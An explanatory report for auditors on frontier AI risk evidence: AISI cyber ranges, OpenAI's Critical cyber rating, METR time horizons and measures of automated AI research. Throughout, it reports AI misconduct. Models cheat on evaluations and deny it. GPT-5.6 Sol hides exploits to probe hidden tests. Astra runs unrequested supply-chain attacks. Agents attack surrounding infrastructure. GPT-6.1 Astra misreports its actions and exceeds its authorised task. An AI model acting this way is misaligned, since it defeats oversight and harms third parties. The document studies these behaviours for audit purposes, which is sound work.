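The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the flag. AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

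Capture-the-flag puzzles are easy to repeat, and a program can check the flag. But each one tests a single skill, and nobody defends the target. They are also now too easy for the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without it, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

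A recorded success may also be false. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The main worry in biology is that a test will miss an ability, but in cyber the auditor also has to read transcripts of the successes to confirm that the model beat the intended target.

### Flaws in real software

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how close the model comes to running its own code on the target. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but a perfect score does not require every attempt to succeed. The model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any one of them succeeds. A model with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 27% chance of a perfect score.

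OpenAI also suspects contamination, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different historical flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), which it is very unlikely to have memorised.

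Outside evidence comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). If the challenges are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 15 to 31 percentage points, so Astra is clearly stronger on this suite. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, describes no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For example, Astra ran its own code in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage such code can do.

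Tests like these show whether a model can break one piece of software. They leave out delivering the exploit to a victim, moving from one machine to the rest of an organisation, and staying unnoticed.

### Simulated attacks on a network

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

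It would be easy to tell the board that the newer checkpoint is twice as good. But the 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, and the two overlap widely. Fisher's exact test compares the results directly. Suppose the checkpoints are equally good, so that the nine successes could have fallen anywhere among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to place them. In 31,060 of these the older checkpoint has three successes or fewer, and in another 31,060 it has six or more:

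p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time. Ten runs of each are therefore too few to establish either that the newer one is better or that the two are equal. By the formula used above for the laboratory trial, AISI would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. Comparing the number of steps completed in each run could reveal a difference with fewer runs, because it also distinguishes between the failed runs.

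Either set of ten runs shows that a model can complete the attack, because one genuine success is enough to show this. Even if the older checkpoint's true success rate were at the bottom of its interval, ten independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. By May, the newer checkpoint had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A board paper that concluded from the April result that the model could not attack industrial systems would have been wrong within weeks.

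Neither range had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a research company. It has stronger security controls, and AISI planted no route to the goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier.

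| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

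Auditors should ask about two of these counts. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and later reported 3 in 10, so it may have run new attempts or rescored old ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would give an interval of 62% to 99.8% for the success rate and leave the conclusion unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the number of attempts matters because even twelve failures would be consistent with a success rate of 22%.

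Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team monitored it or responded. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of their ability to break into one. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the released version has stricter safeguards.

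Other features of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, suggests the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

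### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires them during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it. OpenAI moved from High to Critical in about seven months, and the standard of proof changed during that time.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first model to receive that classification. OpenAI had tested for the High level with CVE-Bench and its own hacking puzzles, but has since retired both because models score too high on them.

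On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the previous few days, along with expert assessments.

The positive finding followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

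- It can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Besides the results on V8, OpenAI cited tests in which its experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. The model had the target's source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of a task. It broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

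These results go further than Irregular's, which included no success against a fully hardened target. The two sets of results are consistent because Irregular used different targets and ran its tests without public internet access. The first condition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes expert-led tests on one browser and one operating system. An auditor should ask which condition OpenAI decided Astra had met and how many systems it counted. A loose reading of "many" does little harm when it leads to more protection, but OpenAI would have to use the same reading when it wants to classify a later model below Critical.

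Zero Energy is more relevant to the second condition because AISI gave the models a goal but no hints. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges and thought it supported OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models.

The auditor can also check whether safeguards took effect in time. Critical capability requires them during development, but a model can acquire the ability before anyone tests for it. The auditor can have the team rerun the decisive tests on saved checkpoints, find the earliest checkpoint that succeeds, and compare its date with the date the stronger controls took effect.

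### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI has also tested whether models attack targets outside their assigned task. In a simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. In AISI's view, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

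An OpenAI test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The company gave them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The two rankings come from different scenarios, so a board should see both results. Agents being tested at AISI and elsewhere have also acted against real organisations, so a threat model that includes only malicious users is incomplete.

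### From capability to the probability of a catastrophe

Someone can accept all these results and still doubt that they make a catastrophe likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures support this comparison, which is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique but doesn't show that either model lacks cyberattack capability.

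The other steps needed for a catastrophe are a harder problem than the attack itself. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. To cause one of these, an attacker would have to get past the model's safeguards, get into the target, avoid or outpace its defenders, and do damage that the victims could not quickly contain. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he warns that Zero Energy does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Neither judgement is an estimate of how often a compromise would become a catastrophe.

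Quantitative risk models try to bridge this gap by splitting the harm into factors that people can estimate separately. A simple one is

expected catastrophes per year = A × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here A is the number of serious attempts per year, p₁ is the chance that an attacker gets into the target, p₂ is the chance that the attacker then has the skill to take over the network, p₃ is the chance that defenders fail to stop the attack, and p₄ is the chance that a takeover causes catastrophic damage. With invented values of 100 attempts and probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01, the result is 0.006 catastrophes per year, or about one in 170 years.

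If a new model raises p₂ from 0.1 to 0.8, the result rises to 0.048, or about one every 21 years. But if defenders also improve and p₃ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the result drops to 0.0048, which is lower than before the new model arrived. A range such as Zero Energy gives evidence about p₂, but none of the ranges described here measured p₃, because none had a live security team.

Experts have to estimate the factors that nobody has measured, usually as ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from those ranges thousands of times and reports the spread of results. If p₁, p₃ and p₄ could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 when all three errors are in the same direction. If the threefold ranges are 95% intervals on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the combined factor is only about 7. The auditor should ask for the reason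 behind any assumption of independence, because a company with weak outer defences may well have a weak security team too.

The number of attempts is just as hard to estimate. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, and attacks that cheap could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and a developer's monitoring and account bans do not affect people who run such a model themselves.

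A risk model is more useful for comparing two situations than for producing an absolute figure, because factors that stay the same cancel out. In the example, raising p₂ eightfold multiplies the expected number of catastrophes by eight, as long as the new model leaves the other values unchanged. A board can use that comparison to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, even if nobody can defend the starting figure of 0.006. If management puts the absolute figure in a risk report, the auditor should ask to see it recalculated using the low and high ends of each expert estimate's range.

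## Evidence on autonomous work and AI research

A model that automates AI research does not by itself kill anyone or shut down a power grid. Developers still treat this ability as a catastrophic-risk threshold, because it could bring other dangers closer and leave less time to prepare for them. Anthropic sets out its reasons in its February 2026 risk report:

- Very fast progress could shift power within and between countries. An authoritarian regime with a self-reinforcing lead in AI might turn it into a lead in weapons and surveillance.
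- Models that develop dangerous goals while doing most of the research could use new technology to cause unlimited harm, up to people losing control of civilisation.
- Automated AI research could speed up AI itself so much that many other risks arrive together.

The speed-up would come from a feedback loop in which a better model does more of the research and so helps produce its successor sooner. The loop could also weaken, for instance if each improvement takes much more research than the last. Anthropic thinks the value at stake could be a multiple of that in its other threat models, but reports no internal consensus on how likely the harm is.

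Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe the threshold as an ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model could therefore meet the threshold by dramatically accelerating the work, even if people still did part of it. An auditor should check that the company has evidence about acceleration as well as full automation.

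### What developers measure

Public benchmarks can show that a model is good at research tasks, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that they cannot show how much models speed up AI development. Measuring this speedup requires evidence from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the public gets such evidence almost entirely through patchy, voluntary releases. An internal auditor can see much more, but every available measure is incomplete.

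| Measure | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Evaluators find the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Whether the ability carries over to vague work that no program can score |
| Timed research tasks | A model works on a research problem, and evaluators compare its result with hours of human work | Whether the model could choose a worthwhile problem |
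| Staff survey | Employees estimate how much a model helps them, or whether it could replace a colleague | Whether their estimates are right |
| Share of work | A rater sorts work records by how much the model did | Whether the research goes any faster |
| Capability trend | The developer tracks how quickly its models improve | Why the pace changed |

Timed research tasks have lost much of their value as evidence that a model lacks the ability to do AI research. SmarterX, a marketing blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a code-optimisation task, exceeding the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic took to represent 40 hours of human work. The same model scored 0.613 on another internal Anthropic suite, based on scaled-down versions of its researchers' projects. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.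 Scoring above 0.6 does not show that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to one, but Anthropic needed other evidence to show that it was not.

Surveys are easy to run and can reveal weaknesses that a model's daily users notice but tests miss. They are less reliable as measures of speed. In the survey for Anthropic's February report, 16 technical staff put their productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. A month later, according to a summary by gentic.news, the median estimate among 130 research staff was about four times the output with Claude Mythos Preview. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026. A sample that large reduces sampling error but does not correct for people misjudging their own speed.

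A randomised trial can correct for this by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. METR ran such a trial with early-2025 models and found that the models slowed experienced open-source developers down. Its newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says the trial design is now unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they most expected AI to speed up, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Many also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret. A frontier AI developer could solve the selection problem by assigning tasks to its own staff at random, but it would still have to measure a whole week's output rather than the time per task.

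### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method turns a large set of passes and failures into one length of time:

1. METR assembles tasks with a definite result that it can score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and their working time becomes each task's length.
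3. The model attempts each task, and METR records how consistently it succeeds.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve comes from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome that is either a success or a failure. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in hours, the curve has the form

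ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the task's length lowers it by b. At p = 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) hours.

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. At one hour, log₂(t) is zero, so a = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Sixteen hours is four doublings, and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201, so b = (1.386 + 0.201)/4 = 0.397. The horizon is 2^(1.386/0.397), or about 11 hours. METR fits the curve to many tasks at once, so the points do not lie exactly on it.

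eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a horizon of 11 hours refers to human working time, not to how long the model can run. A 50% success rate is also far from reliable, and the invented model's 80% horizon is only one hour. The 11-hour figure does not apply to every kind of work that takes a person that long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress is easy to verify, but doing much worse where the work needs strategic judgement.

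### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

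METR's standard practice is to count these runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Under the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If the cheating runs count as successes, the estimate far exceeds the lengths at which METR trusts its tasks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

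The invented model shows why the horizon can move so far. Suppose it cheated on some of its 16-hour tasks, and counting those runs as successes raises its success rate on tasks of that length from 45% to 65%. The curve then falls so slowly that it crosses 50% at about 150 hours. This 20-percentage-point increase multiplies the horizon by 13 and puts it well beyond the longest task in the test.

Discarding the cheating runs works only if the model cheats on a representative sample of tasks. With Sol, it left METR without data on several long tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. Counting the runs as failures may make the 11.3-hour estimate too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with skills it did not show. The results of these last two methods should roughly bracket what METR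 would have found if it could have prevented the cheating.

An auditor who finds a figure like this in a board paper should first ask whether the company's conclusion holds under all three treatments. Suppose the company had set its limit at 40 hours, about a working week. Sol would be below the limit if its result were 11.3 hours but above it if the result were 71, so the test could not support a claim that the model was under the limit. Averaging the three figures would not help, because they rest on incompatible assumptions about the same runs.

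The auditor should also check that the team chose its scoring rule before seeing the scores, as METR did. A specialist can read a sample of both the flagged runs and the unflagged successes, since the estimate depends on how well METR detects cheating.

The most useful remedy is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. The model then has to solve them honestly or fail, and either result is informative. METR believes that the prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so the team should record any changes to either.

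METR still said it did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or reach the Critical level for AI Self-Improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. An auditor would have to examine both grounds, because OpenAI supplied the scores for its own model and a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump.

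A time horizon estimate can be stronger evidence when cheating does not dominate the result. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range is wide, but even the top of it was less than a working day, and METR could cite it in judging the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

### A quarter of the work, but less than twice the speed

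In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This seems hard to reconcile with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, in which Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI.

The 26% comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. Anthropic had its own models use Slack messages and other internal work records to rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

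The index measures who does the work, while the twofold threshold concerns how fast the research advances. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, connects the two. If a process has several parts, and part i takes a share fᵢ of the original time and becomes sᵢ times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed. The remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the overall speed-up would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times.

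Of course, Claude also helps with much of the rest. Suppose the work it leads goes five times as fast, the 64% on which it collaborates goes 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% does not change. The result is

1 / (0.26/5 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10/1) = 1.73

If the collaborative work went twice as fast instead, the result would be 2.12. Whether Anthropic passes the twofold mark therefore depends heavily on how much Claude speeds up the work it does not lead, which the 26% figure does not measure. These speeds are invented, and the calculation assumes that shares of work equal shares of time, which may be wrong.

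Human review is one limit on the pace of AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become a constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. Experiments also have to wait for computing power, however quickly a model designs them. Claude may also lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If many of them did useful but minor jobs, Claude's share of the work could rise a great deal with little effect on the pace of research.

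So both findings can be true, but an auditor has to test them separately. For the 26%, the main questions are whether the ratings are right and what the company counted:

- Have people rate a random sample of the records without seeing the model's rating. With 400 records, the share would be accurate to about four percentage points, provided the raters agree on what separates AL3 from AL4.
- Have another developer's model rate the same records, in case Claude overstates or understates its own part.
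- Rate the February and August records again with one model and one set of instructions. Otherwise, part of the rise could come from a change in the rater or in how staff keep records.
- Recalculate the share with each task weighted by the staff time it would have taken. A hundred small fixes should not outweigh one difficult research project.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to let embedded outside evaluators monitor the index. An internal auditor can do most of this monitoring without waiting for them.

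The claim about acceleration is harder to test because it needs a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Surveys are a poor guide because staff who report doubled or quadrupled output are describing their own work, and much of the gain may be lost while that work waits for review or computing time. In February Anthropic also tracked how much more computing power its previous model would have needed to match the new one. Its best estimate was that progress had been steady for about a year, but it had little confidence in this.

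Trends of this kind show acceleration only after it has happened. If a capability index normally rises by 15 points a year, doubling the rate of progress would add an extra 3.75 points in three months and 7.5 in six. With a standard error of 2 points on each reading, the 95% margin on the difference between two readings is about 5.5 points, so three months would be too short to detect the doubling. The word "sustained" in the threshold lengthens the delay further. Even a clear acceleration would not show that AI caused it, because the company might have bought more chips or hired more researchers in the same period.

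The company could get more direct evidence by randomly selecting some teams to have less access to Claude for a few weeks and comparing their output with that of other teams. This would be expensive and would miss slower effects. The auditor can at least ask how close the company believes it is to the threshold of 2 and how uncertain that estimate is. In November, the interval around the estimate thezvi cited for Claude Mythos 5.2 included 2, so a reassuring answer from September may no longer have held.

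### METR's review of Anthropic's February argument

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued briefly that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low for the time being. It judged that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key domains. It treated AI research as an "early proxy" for the other domains because it understood that field best. Its overall assessment was that the risk was "very low".

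Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff because several of its automated tests were close to saturation or past their limits. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (another term for the harness). According to the report, none of them believed it did. They said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

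METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR grades each objection by its effect. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim, and a critical one would make METR disagree with the key conclusion. It found no critical issues and four significant ones:

- *The proxy lacks an argument.* To call the whole risk very low, Anthropic would have to show that automation is unlikely in every relevant field. METR thinks AI research probably is an early indicator, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing it with fields such as cybersecurity and weapons research.
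- *The answers were too coarse.* The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who put the chance at 1% and somebody who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box.
- *Staff may misjudge the model.* METR's trials with developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical of their ability to judge the most that better tools could get out of a model they had barely used.
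- *Full automation is not necessary.* A model that wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results could greatly speed up AI progress even if people still chose the direction. Ruling out full automation does not rule this out.

The last objection concerns the other half of Anthropic's own threshold, dramatic acceleration, so better survey answers about replacing an entry-level researcher would not have addressed that objection.

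METR also listed three minor issues, including the sample of 16 and the framing of the survey. The survey was described to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level of protection, and its most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do.

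The remaining minor issue concerns Anthropic's follow-up with the five of 16 respondents (31%) who did not at first choose "unlikely". Anthropic explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. The follow-up changed the result considerably. Because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, the auditor cannot tell whether any of the other 11 would have revised their answers in the opposite direction.

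One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted the missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

That error is the main difference between METR's two versions of the review, both of which it sent to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. The original covers the risk report as it then stood and lists the miscount as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. It also lists as a minor issue that the report slightly overstated the survey result by leaving out that the question was about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. METR removed both issues from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct them.

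METR therefore makes no complaint about Anthropic's presentation in the updated review, but only because it assumes the corrections would appear in the public report. Its other objections and overall judgement are the same in both versions. METR recommends the original because it assesses the report that Anthropic published. An auditor who cites the updated version should check that the public report now contains the corrections.

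Anthropic's recorded replies address the survey, but they do not supply the missing argument for the proxy or respond to the point about partial automation. Anthropic did give METR further unpublished details, including examples of the model's mistakes and results on a capability index. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough.

METR recommends that later surveys use a larger sample and neutral wording, and that they either include an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let participants enter any percentage. It also wants Anthropic to report how much time participants had spent with the model. METR suggests tracking how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different research inputs, because these measures might reveal a change sooner than surveys would.

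METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and several months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. When the model came out, thezvi similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release it under its existing protections, but that the process behind the decision was breaking down.

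An auditor can follow METR and report two findings, first that management's argument does not establish that the risk is very low, and second what the rest of the evidence suggests about the risk. A board may conclude from the first alone that the model is dangerous, which METR never claimed, or from the second alone that the company's method works.

The date of the evidence matters too. The months of uneventful public use came after February, so they could not have informed a decision made then. If the auditor is judging whether Anthropic had enough support for its conclusion at the time, later evidence cannot make up for any that was missing, even though it makes the conclusion more credible now.

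The method's weakness would be more serious with a stronger model. Staff who thought that model had a 45% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months would tick the same box as colleagues who had put the chance for Opus 4.6 at 2%, and the company could again report that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

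## Evidence from incidents and tests of model behaviour

A model that can break into a company's network is dangerous in the hands of an attacker. It may also be dangerous when nobody asks it to attack, but that depends on how it behaves, which capability tests do not measure. Evidence about behaviour comes from staged tests, reviews of real use and records of incidents. An auditor cannot rely on staged tests or incident records alone, because test designers do not think of every situation and some incidents go unnoticed.

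### What a staged test reports

In a behavioural test, evaluators give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to do something it shouldn't, such as cheating, lying about its work or using systems outside the task. They run the scenario many times, and a person or another model grades each run. The result is the share of runs in which the model misbehaved.

That share depends on both the model and the software and instructions around it. After its agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. A good result for the customer product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a research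 environment.

A few confirmed cases of deception are enough to show that a model sometimes deceives. A clean result proves much less, because companies run their models far more often than they test them. Suppose a model does something harmful in one run out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 independent runs has a 90% chance of finding nothing:

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

If a model behaves harmfully in one run in 10,000, a company that runs it 100,000 times should expect about ten harmful runs, and the chance of having none is below 0.01%. After n test runs with no harmful behaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n, so the company would need about 300,000 clean test runs to be confident that the rate is no more than one in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

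Repeating a test does not help if it leaves out the situation that matters. For example, testing one agent alone cannot show what hundreds of agents will do if they find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

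Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. An agent that works harder to get past obstacles may also try to get past limits its users have set, and Jain acknowledged that the balance is difficult. If a new model has a higher completion rate, auditors should ask whether the model also exceeds its authority more often.

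The cancellation is a documented case of test results changing a decision, which is what Gomez and colleagues tell auditors to look for. The press accounts give no rates, sample sizes or pass mark, so an auditor would need OpenAI's written standard and its date. The auditor should also find out whether the standard was absolute or relative to earlier versions, because Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes a decline compared with earlier versions. Comparing each model only with the last one could miss a series of small declines, which is also a weakness of Anthropic's CB-2 comparisons.

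A company may still be using a cancelled model internally. Jain said that OpenAI's standard is particularly high for models it releases to users, so an auditor should ask what standard applies to internal use. OpenAI planned to investigate the decline and train the underlying model further. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and an auditor would want to see that model's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, with the same harness and grading.

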